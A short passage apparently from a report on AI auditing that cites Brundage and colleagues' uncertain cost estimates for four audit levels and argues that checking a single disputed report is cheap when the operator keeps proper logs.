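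Cost limits how much of the evidence anyone reads. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit about $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Automation and sampling may lower these costs, but AI readers overlook some evidence and small samples miss rare events. Checking a single disputed report should cost far less than any of these audits if the operator has kept the right logs, because the auditor may need only a few files.
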